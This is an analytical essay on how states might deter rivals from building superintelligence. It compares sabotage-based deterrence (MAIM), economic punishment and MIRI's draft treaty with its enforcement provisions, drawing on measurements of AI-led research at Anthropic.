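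The same secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug has no reason to change course. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that both governments know of it and know that the other knows. A particular operation can then stay secret without hiding the general danger.

Overt sabotage, such as an attack that shuts down a data center's cooling or electricity, makes it clear to the target that someone wants the project to stop. The kinetic threshold separates cyberattacks from physical force. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary, and they want states to develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

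The top rung combines two different threats. One is to attack many data centers, which would still disable AI development but would also wreck much of the commercial AI industry. The other is to impose costs on non-AI assets as punishment.

Punishment also has a role in MAIM when a state tries to protect its data center by burying it, at great expense. Rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction, which would be denial. They could also threaten non-AI assets "long before it goes online", which would be punishment, because attacking those assets would not itself stop the digging. This threat avoids the weakness of punishing a program that has already succeeded, because the target can still abandon the site. MAIM thus relies on denial while rivals can still disable the project, and keeps punishment available for when they are about to lose that ability.

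### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAD works through retaliation, so the victim's weapons must survive the attack and the victim must know whom to hit.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM cannot offer the same reliable retaliation or the same certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither. Under MAIM, the deterrer disrupts the project once it sees an imminent threat, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear program, instead of waiting to be attacked. Sabotage can stop the project regardless of who carries it out, so a government that expects someone to break its data center has a reason not to build it, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

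This reply is sound for denial. Anonymity may even make the threat more credible, since a deterrer that expects to escape blame has less retaliation to fear. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A quiet, deniable operation is poorly suited to that purpose, because the target must recognize the damage as an attack, work out what provoked it and know whom to negotiate with.

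The original paper also draws a less sharp contrast with retaliation. Its conclusion warns that a state seeking a monopoly on power can expect "a retaliatory response from rivals". The threats against non-AI assets fit that wording better than they fit the later account. The word "preemption" is open to dispute too. Strategists usually reserve it for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and call it prevention when the danger is further off. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. Someone who rejects that premise will call the attack preventive.

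MAIM also has a different standard of success from MAD, which has to prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. Hendrycks and Khoja ask MAIM to hold off destabilizing AI projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They add that MAD has survived even though its textbook assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure second-strike forces, have come under strain, so MAIM would not necessarily fail if it didn't meet those assumptions.

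### Why supporters expect it to be steadier

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a race in which states would be tempted to attack each other anyway. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke a mistaken strike with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The ability to sabotage a project gives such a country a less drastic option.

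Hendrycks and Khoja also regard sabotage as proportionate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits the bid for total dominance, and that disabling the project is self-defense. The escalation ladder is meant to keep the response proportionate, since a state can start with mild interference and go further only if the rival persists. They defend sabotaging even a rival that would race regardless, in response to the objection that a state loses its program whether it stops or is attacked.

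Starting with limited attacks also gives the target room to back down. Delaney expects that if China were the deterrer, it would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time for a settlement. The United States could then slow down and cite its own safety concerns, which would spare it the humiliation of openly yielding. This depends on both governments escalating slowly, which might not be possible in a crisis.

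Supporters also hope to confine the damage to the program. In the Frazier interview, Hendrycks calls for "surgical" sabotage and recommends building data centers away from cities, much as the nuclear powers placed missile silos in remote areas. An attack on a power plant would then be less likely to black out a city. But remote siting also makes an attack more likely, because in the model a deterrer that expects to lose less from striking will strike on weaker evidence. This makes the threat more believable to a government considering a forbidden project, but it also makes a government with a harmless project more likely to be attacked by mistake.

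A government in that position would have good reason to show rivals what its data centers were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Inspections would also help states avoid attacking facilities that only run consumer services. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries accepted unarmed surveillance flights to show that they were not concealing missile deployments. Inspecting AI is harder because an inspector who reads the code could steal valuable secrets. They suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though they call this idea speculative. Later, states might install joint off-switches, and eventually they might develop superintelligence slowly under shared supervision, with an agreement on how to divide the benefits.

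*Against racing to AGI* adds that mutual sabotage would slow both countries, whereas a race leads each to speed up its own development to stay ahead. The paper also says this stability depends on the quieter methods continuing to work. If only missiles could stop a project, the deterrer would have no mild response left.

### An intelligence recursion as the trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI designs its own successors rather than merely assisting human researchers. Their example begins with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI, and that generation designs the one after it. Even if this workforce sped up AI progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

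The recursion poses both of the dangers that would lead a state to intervene. It could turn a small lead into a monopoly on power, and the authors think running it at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. Even the developer's allies would have reason to object. Not every dangerous ability would justify sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier that AI with expert knowledge of biology would mainly be dangerous in the hands of terrorists, so the great powers would do better to cooperate on keeping it from them. AI that could locate nuclear submarines, by contrast, would threaten a rival state directly.

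No company had announced a full recursion by late 2026, but AI was doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude leads. According to a summary by Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March. Leading meant that Claude took a high-level request and did most of the task, after which a person approved the result. No part of the work was fully automated.

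Claude itself produced these ratings. Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff and found that Claude matched a staff member exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members matched each other 35% of the time. The figure is reasonably consistent with human judgment, but it does not mean that Anthropic was 26% of the way to a recursion, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. In separate ratings that Globaia reproduces, the research group Epoch AI found that people at the leading companies still chose what to work on and how to divide computing power, and AI only helped them think.

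For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025 and attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Despite this speedup, Anthropic had not crossed the line by Hendrycks's definition.

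### Precise and ambiguous red lines

David Abecassis objects that a recursion would come too late to serve as a red line, because it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks rather than the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if he is right, the same inspections could support a limit set earlier.

Delaney suggests that a country could also use salami tactics, enlarging its computing capacity and training runs little by little so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen without any plan to deceive. From March to August 2026, Claude's share of the work was 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. The largest rise came in May, but a foreign government that saw the share go from 3% to 12% could not tell from this that it was time for sabotage.

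Even people close to the work find it hard to tell when such lines have been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has dramatically accelerated progress, to roughly twice its fastest earlier pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a spy who stole the same documents would face the same uncertainty.

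*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that deterrence requires red lines that a rival can monitor and that governments have clearly communicated, which is a stricter standard than MAIM meets. One of its example red lines is training a model that reaches an advanced level of cyberattack ability. This ability would be easier to test than autonomy in research, but the deterrer might learn the result only after the model existed.

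Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behavior. Delaney points out that no one has specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja do, however, regard "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as too empty a term to serve as a threshold, and they expect continuing talks between governments to make the lines clearer.

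The examples show that ambiguity can deter, but they support punishment better than denial. The power grid is the clearest case, since the generals' threat is nuclear retaliation. In the Frazier interview, Hendrycks also credits economic interdependence for China's restraint. If a target sees only a 50% chance that its next step will provoke a response, a deterrer that relies on punishment can compensate by doubling the penalty, but one that relies purely on denial cannot, because even a perfect attack would then stop the project only half the time, far below the 94% required in the model. Courts also decide what "reasonable" means after hearing both sides, whereas a government may learn where a rival drew its line only when its own data center fails.

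Ambiguity works better against small steps, because each brings only a small gain. Suppose that a slightly larger training run is worth 5 to the target, and that an attack would both stop the run and destroy an existing AI industry worth 20. A 20% chance of attack would then cancel the run's expected benefit. But a deterrer that responds proportionately would not destroy an industry over one slightly larger run. It would choose a milder response from the bottom of the ladder, which would give the target less reason to avoid the next small step.

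## The case for threatening wider costs

A deterrer that threatens only the AI program has few ways to penalize each small step toward superintelligence. If it also threatens the target's trade, finances or military assets, it has many more. Even so, few writers recommend punishment as the first choice. Most who support it do so because they doubt that sabotage would work, and some of them dislike the conclusion.

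Mazarr, for instance, wants the United States to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools" against a country that attacks with superintelligence, not one that is still developing it. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft international agreement against superintelligence comes closest to being an exception. It provides for sanctions and asset restrictions, and allows narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail. However, these measures would enforce a shared agreement rather than a single rival's demands.

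### From doubts about sabotage to heavier threats

David Abecassis gives the main argument for punishment in MIRI's April 2025 essay on MAIM. He expects sabotage to delay a program and make it more expensive, but probably not to stop it. A country that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance can accept a delay if it still wins in the end. Deterring such a country would probably require threatening wider harm, including attacks on assets unrelated to AI.

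In the illustrative model, the target expects to gain 80 and spend 5. Suppose the deterrer is certain to respond, but its sabotage only delays success by a year, and each year of delay makes success worth 10% less to the target. The expected gain falls from 80 to 72, which leaves 67 after the cost of trying. The deterrer would have to add an outside cost of 67, compared with 75 if it used no sabotage. Even with a five-year delay, it would have to add about 42. These figures assume that no rival overtakes the target during the delay. If one did, the delay would be far more damaging to the target.

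Abecassis does not endorse threatening punishment. He considers it much more dangerous than denial because it is more likely to escalate out of control, and he would prefer to set limits much earlier in AI development.

In their critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney raise similar doubts about sabotage, pointing out that the target could rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere. But they discuss punishment as a way to protect an AI program. The United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged its AI projects. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

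A deterrer may prefer economic punishment to sabotage because the target is likely to retaliate in kind. A government that would respond to a missile strike with missiles is more likely to respond to tariffs with tariffs of its own. The deterrer therefore has less to fear from carrying out an economic threat, which makes the threat more credible.

Some military strategists have come to doubt deterrence by denial for similar reasons. In *Six reasons the Pentagon should retire 'deterrence by denial'* (Defense One, 2023), Bryan Clark and Dan Patt argue that the United States probably could not completely prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They prefer to make China's leaders uncertain of success and worried about the consequences. One of their reasons is that China can add ships and vehicles more cheaply than the United States can add weapons able to hit them. That reason does not apply to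 AI, because a data center can cost billions of dollars and a missile costs far less.

### What a weak or poorly informed state can threaten

A state that cannot reach a rival's data centers may still be able to hurt that rival elsewhere. For this reason, under Nakao's model, weak defenders should rely on punishment. The political scientist Joseph Nye observes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that a state can respond to a cyberattack by other means, just as it can send aircraft against an invading army.

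Nye also describes a possible case of retaliation by a weaker state. The Stuxnet attack destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2012 and 2013, hackers disrupted American banks, and some analysts believe Iran was retaliating. Iran had little hope of disabling the American cyber program, but it could attack the banks. Nye judges that such attacks had modest effects, and a country that expected to dominate the world would probably accept much greater harm.

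Smaller countries may have more leverage through what they supply. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers could stop sending AI chips to the leading country or withdraw diplomatic and military support. Withholding chips would hinder the program directly, while closing a military base to the leading country's forces would punish the country. A country that could not sabotage an American data center might still host a base that the United States badly wants to keep.

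Punishment may also help a deterrer that cannot observe the program closely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular. The deterrer threatens to attack if the target crosses a red line, but it needs inspectors to learn whether the target has crossed it. If the target refuses to admit them, the deterrer has no evidence of a violation to justify the attack. Abecassis concludes that the deterrer would have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI development, such as ordinary data centers or non-AI assets.

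The deterrer can see that inspectors were refused even when it cannot see the program, so it could make refusal the red line. It might threaten to disable any large data center that stayed closed to inspectors. The attack would be denial if the data center housed the forbidden project and punishment if it only ran shopping websites, and the deterrer might never learn which it had carried out. Trade penalties avoid this problem because the deterrer does not have to guess what is inside the data center.

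Abecassis thinks such threats may have no precedent. He warns that states have reason to resist blackmail, and that coerced inspections would need very close scrutiny because a target could open its harmless sites and hide the others.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is at least a partial precedent for threatening wider costs. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions that had damaged its whole economy. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the limits. After that, a government might doubt that opening its data centers to inspectors would bring lasting relief.

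### Penalties that a state can raise or lift

A government can impose economic penalties in small steps. It might start with one AI company, then penalize a whole industry, and eventually cut off the target's banks. According to Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online forum, defenders of sanctions value them as a middle step between friendly relations and open warfare.

The deterrer can also remove these penalties if the target complies. This matters because, as Schelling argued, a victim gives in only if it believes that doing so will end the pain. A deterrer can lift a tariff in a day, but it cannot restore a data center it has destroyed. The target can no longer save that data center by stopping, so the deterrer must threaten something else.

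The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) makes a general case for adding punishment to denial in cyberspace. Governments and companies have concentrated on keeping hackers out and restoring systems quickly after an attack. Attacks have continued on an enormous scale. Microsoft, which funded the study, reportedly blocks 600 million a day. The Stimson Center wants states to agree on rules, identify attackers more consistently and impose penalties that outweigh what the attackers hope to gain. It recommends treaties and domestic laws that would publicly commit states to respond.

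Only part of this argument applies to AI programs. Hackers can try again very cheaply, so even good defenses let some of them through, but a bid for superintelligence takes a great deal of money and time. Punishing an AI program is simpler in one respect, because a state that finds a forbidden data center generally knows which government to punish, while victims of a cyberattack often struggle to prove who was behind it.

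The Stimson Center notes that severe cyberattacks are rarer than minor ones, perhaps because states expect consequences. If so, this is evidence that threats of punishment can deter attacks. But Nye explains that severe attacks are also hard to carry out, because attackers may not fully understand a complex network and its owner may fix the weakness they planned to use.

According to the same study, states avoid punishing espionage harshly because they spy too and do not want to suffer the same penalties. This obstacle could be worse for AI. The United States and China both run advanced AI programs, and if either punished the other for a certain kind of research, it would invite the same punishment unless it gave up that research itself.

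### How often denial and punishment have worked

Most of the evidence comparing denial with punishment comes from air warfare. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, a total of 40 cases. For each, he asked whether military pressure had made the target accept the attacker's demands, and how much the bombing had contributed. Coercion succeeded most often when it defeated the enemy's military strategy, while attacks on the enemy's economy, people or leaders seldom worked. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape still described punishment as "rarely, if ever, effective".

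Pape's comparison of two American bombing campaigns in Vietnam illustrates the finding. Bombing from 1965 to 1968 did not persuade North Vietnam to end its insurgency in the South. A similar campaign in 1972 persuaded the North to negotiate, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. By then the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a large conventional invasion, which aircraft could help the South Vietnamese army stop. Pape thinks punishment may have worked in only one case, Kosovo in 1999, when Serbia gave up the province after NATO bombed Serbia, but he considers the threat of a ground invasion a better explanation.

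Later statistical work supports the same broad conclusion. Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, analyzed all attempts at coercion by air power between 1917 and 1999. According to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), 19 of the 53 attempts (36%) succeeded. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target was more vulnerable militarily, but greater civilian vulnerability made no difference. Attackers did worse when they demanded a change of leadership. If a government believes it will fall unless it builds superintelligence first, a demand to stop may meet similar resistance.

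War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, reports that critics often found Pape's categories too mechanistic. Major Simon Mace argues in *Bombing to Win*, an article that takes its title from Pape's book, that punishment, not denial, ended the war in the Pacific. That war ended after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Even if Mace is right, few governments would threaten anything comparable over an AI training run.

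The bombing studies favor denial, but they support attacking data centers less than they first appear to. The denial Pape recommends mostly means destroying armies in the field, usually with ground troops nearby. Data centers would be far behind the front, and he concluded that strategic bombing, which strikes such targets, was not the best way to achieve denial. The studies also cover attempts to change an opponent's behavior, often during a war. A threat that deterred an opponent beforehand would not have led to bombing, so neither study would have counted it.

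Economic sanctions have a disputed record. In the best-known study, summarized in the Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged that sanctions worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, a rate they gave as 34%. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both sides cite this study. Supporters of sanctions welcome a success rate higher than skeptics had claimed, while skeptics question the study's method.

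Pape, one of the skeptics, accepted only 5 of the 115 cases (4.3%) as successes, according to the lecture notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. He attributed 18 of the other 35 claimed successes to the direct or indirect use of force, and in 8 more he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. CNAS (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security, puts the academic consensus on success rates higher, at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones, counting any meaningful change in behavior as a success.

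The similar success rates for sanctions and bombing are not directly comparable, because the studies define success differently and the demands varied greatly. Releasing a prisoner is much easier than giving up superintelligence. On the other hand, counting only the sanctions that governments imposed leaves out cases where the target gave in to the threat alone.

The CNAS article also advises governments to aim for major, immediate damage. This conflicts with one of the main attractions of sanctions, that a deterrer can start gently. Increasing sanctions slowly gives the target time to negotiate, but also time to find other suppliers and continue its program.

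### Costs that a determined target might accept

A country might endure severe sanctions to get superintelligence, particularly if it feared a rival would get there first. Delaney argues that most countries value their sovereignty above everything else and would take large risks to preserve it. He is explaining why China might attack an American AI program, but the fear of losing sovereignty could also make China continue its own program under sanctions. The Stimson Center, which advocates more punishment in cyberspace, accepts that deterring someone strongly committed to a course of action can be nearly impossible.

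The timing of sanctions makes the problem worse. They do much of their damage year by year, so threatening them is more likely to deter a distant bid for superintelligence than one that is almost complete. In the original example, an outside cost of 75 was enough to deter the target. Suppose sanctions are certain to cost it 25 a year until its program succeeds, after which it can ignore them. If it expects to succeed in two years, it faces a cost of only 50 and goes ahead, but if it expects to need four, it faces a cost of 100 and stops.

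These calculations treat governments as if they cared only about average outcomes. Abecassis points out that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of a very bad result might deter leaders even when the average favors going ahead. He adds that fear, ambition or domestic pressure could have the opposite effect. A government convinced that it faces permanent subjugation may think stopping is riskier than continuing.

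Private companies run much of the AI development that a deterrer would want to stop. Abecassis suggests that governments may let them continue for fear of losing any chance the country has of winning. Sanctions could pressure the companies directly, since they depend on customers, lenders and foreign suppliers, and a company might slow down for commercial reasons even if its government wanted it to continue. But a government that cared enough could cover the losses with subsidies.

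### Penalties between the United States and China

The United States and China can do each other a great deal of economic harm without using force. The United States can raise tariffs, blacklist Chinese companies and cut banks off from the dollar. China can restrict American companies' access to its factories and customers, or limit exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons.

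The two countries used several of these measures in 2025. In April, the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and restricted exports of several rare earths, which left some carmakers short of magnets. In May, both governments agreed to cut the tariffs sharply.

Each country could hurt the other within weeks, and neither wanted the full tariffs to last. But neither was asking the other to give up advanced AI, so the episode is weak evidence of how much they would endure for superintelligence. A country also cannot threaten to impose a penalty that is already in force, so the more of these measures the two governments use in ordinary trade disputes, the fewer they have left to threaten over AI.

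Export controls on AI chips are a borderline case between denial and threats of wider costs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Abecassis describes such controls as something states already do to stop AI progress, which would make them a form of denial. Delaney lists them with sanctions and proxy wars, as pressure not directly related to AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the MAIM proposal, distinguishes between keeping chips away from terrorists, which is the proposal's main concern, and keeping them away from powerful states.

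Controls on the chips a country needs for training fit the definition of denial better, because they make the program less likely to succeed. If they cut the target's chance of success from 80% to 50%, the target would still expect a net gain of 45 and go ahead, but the deterrer could now stop it with an expected penalty of 45 instead of 75. Controls can therefore make punishment more effective even when they don't deter the target by themselves.

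Permanent controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. The United States could turn the controls into a deterrent by allowing sales as long as China avoided an intelligence recursion and stopping sales if one began.

The United States has already used chip sales as a bargaining tool, though not to deter AI development. In July 2025 it said it would let the chip designer Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, and the commerce secretary linked the decision to a deal over rare earth magnets. Offering chips for magnets is ordinary economic coercion, even though the chips are AI hardware.

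The classification could also change as China's chip industry improves. Once China could make enough chips for its most advanced models, an American embargo would no longer hold back the program. It might still raise costs for Chinese companies in other industries, and keeping it in place for that reason would be punishment.

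## The case for earlier limits enforced by agreement

A deterrer that waits until a rival is close to superintelligence leaves little time for sabotage or sanctions to work. Several researchers, most of them at MIRI, therefore propose setting the red line much earlier, at something visible such as the production of AI chips or their concentration in large data centers. They also want states to agree on the limit, so that states making threats would be enforcing a shared rule instead of one country's demand.

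### Why an early limit is easier to enforce

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after starting to try. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, other states have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a country might need a decade or more if the world had first decommissioned its AI chips and the means of making them. A country that already had the chips could move much faster. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). A country with AI that could already do AI research on its own might not need to build anything.

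A longer breakout time strengthens sanctions and lets the deterrer attack more than once. In the illustrative model, pure denial required about a 94% chance of stopping the target, so if there is time for only one attack, it must be about 94% reliable. If there is time for five, each needs only about a 43% chance of success, assuming that the deterrer is certain to act, the attacks are independent and one success ends the attempt.

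Early violations are also easier to see. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Before training, a deterrer can look for very large data centers. Afterward, any small cluster might hold a copy of the model, and nobody yet knows how to prove that an owner has deleted all the copies.

An agreement that binds both sides also gives the target less reason to cross the line. Suppose that 60 of the 100 points it would gain from success come from not losing to its rival. If it trusts the agreement to hold the rival back, success is worth only 40 points. The chance of failure needed to deter it then falls from 94% to 84%, and the outside cost needed falls from 75 to 27.

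### From Yudkowsky's article to a draft agreement

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use to train a model. The cap would fall over time as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also asked nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

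MIRI developed the idea in its April 2025 essay on MAIM, which suggested chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power as red lines. A month later, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* described a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. The regime might arise without an agreement, but agreements could make it more stable. For example, states could make projects easier to watch and sabotage by banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

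With enough of these changes, the regime would resemble MIRI's preferred "Off Switch," which would let governments jointly halt dangerous AI development whenever they chose. MIRI does not think mutual threats are enough, because countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to build an AI that nobody could control.

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues puts this into treaty language. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training,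 which would otherwise reduce the computing power needed to train equally capable models each year. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft lets any member state take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is violating the agreement, or is about to, in order to build superintelligence. The offender may be a government or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. Members have to try milder measures first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations.

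| Measure | Stage | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions and economic sanctions | Before force | Punishment, or denial if they cut off AI chips |
| Asset restrictions | Before force | Mostly punishment |
| Visa bans | Before force | Mostly punishment |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Before force | Neither, though the Council could order either |
| Cyber sabotage of AI development | Last resort | Denial |
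| Seizing chip clusters | Last resort | Denial |
| Destroying AI hardware or disabling facilities | Last resort | Denial |

The draft begins with punishment and leaves denial for last, which roughly reverses MAIM's escalation ladder. That ladder begins with quiet sabotage and ends with threats to non-AI assets. An early limit makes the draft's order practical because it gives sanctions time to work. But a government could easily describe a suspected superintelligence project as time-sensitive and go straight to sabotage or airstrikes.

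The force must be necessary and proportionate. Members must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical", and they may not use an attack to annex territory or change a government. The attacking state must immediately, or as soon as security permits, make public its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. These rules partly meet Schelling's requirement that the victim believe compliance will end the pain. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterward.

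### What states would give up

An early limit stops much harmless work along with the dangerous work. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models, and that research on specific applications such as drug discovery or self-driving cars could continue. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, with an organization founded at the start. At the end of the period, the organization would specify the conditions under which AI development would be safe. Once those conditions were met, states could raise the computing limit in steps.

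Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, even a state certain of winning would do better on average to pause if it thought the loss from a catastrophe was more than about 5.7 times the gain from victory, both measured relative to pausing. In the model, if both states fear catastrophe enough, each is better off pausing whatever the other does. In another case, the leading state pauses, but the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement would then need a credible threat against the trailing state.

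### States that refuse to join or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Their draft agreement denies AI chips to nonmembers, which hinders those countries' AI programs and gives them a reason to join. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force could manage a few holdouts, but that too many untracked chips in those countries could make enforcement impossible.

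A member could also leave. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite UN sanctions. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it remains subject to Protective Actions.

Finke recommends requiring only four months' notice to leave the agreement. Members might need to leave quickly to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center took four months. A longer notice period would give members more time to stop a state that leaves to race, but it would also delay a state that leaves because the others have failed to stop an outsider.

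### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Under the draft, a member that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has five days to explain itself. The matter can then go to the Executive Council, which may require extra monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The Council can also order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, but this requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

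Each of them could still act on its own intelligence, because Article XII does not require the Council's prior approval. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. This flexibility makes enforcement more likely, but it leaves the accuser to decide whether to act in the most dangerous cases.

Better monitoring would reduce these disputes but not end them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes the technical means of verification from the institution that settles disputes and penalizes violations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from technical experts. The treaty they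 signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley also warns that inspections expose secrets as well as violations.

### Force and the UN Charter

Scher and colleagues justify Protective Actions under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense. They argue that superintelligence could arrive so quickly that states may have to act before it exists.

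This reading is contested. Article 51 refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept a first strike against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept one against a danger that may be years away. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. The Charter also prohibits threats of force, so threatening a strike could be illegal even if nobody carried it out. Economic sanctions face fewer legal obstacles.

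Setting the limit earlier weakens the legal case for force. The deterrer gains time to respond, but the more time it has, the harder it is to argue that the danger is imminent.

Members could answer that they consented to enforcement when they signed. That argument does not cover states that never joined, and the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. Security Council approval would be a firmer basis. The United States and China each have a veto, so an agreement between them would make the Council more likely to approve action against a smaller state, though either could still veto action against itself.

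Scher and colleagues also cite precedents, including Stuxnet and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents do not show that the law permits such attacks.

### Whether a joint threat is more believable

Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military enforcement. The reply is that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to stop someone else's. This is persuasive when a government joined the agreement because it feared losing control of AI, but less so when it joined under pressure or to keep a rival from pulling ahead.

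A joint threat has clear advantages because members can share intelligence and their promise not to retaliate reduces the expected loss for whoever attacks. If that promise halved the attacker's expected loss in the illustrative model, from 20 to 10, an attack would be worthwhile with at least a 12.5% chance of success, down from 25%.

But requiring a joint decision can also prevent action. If four states each have an independent 80% chance of favoring an attack, the chance that all four agree is 41%. The draft avoids this problem by letting any member act alone, although each may then wait for another to take the risk.

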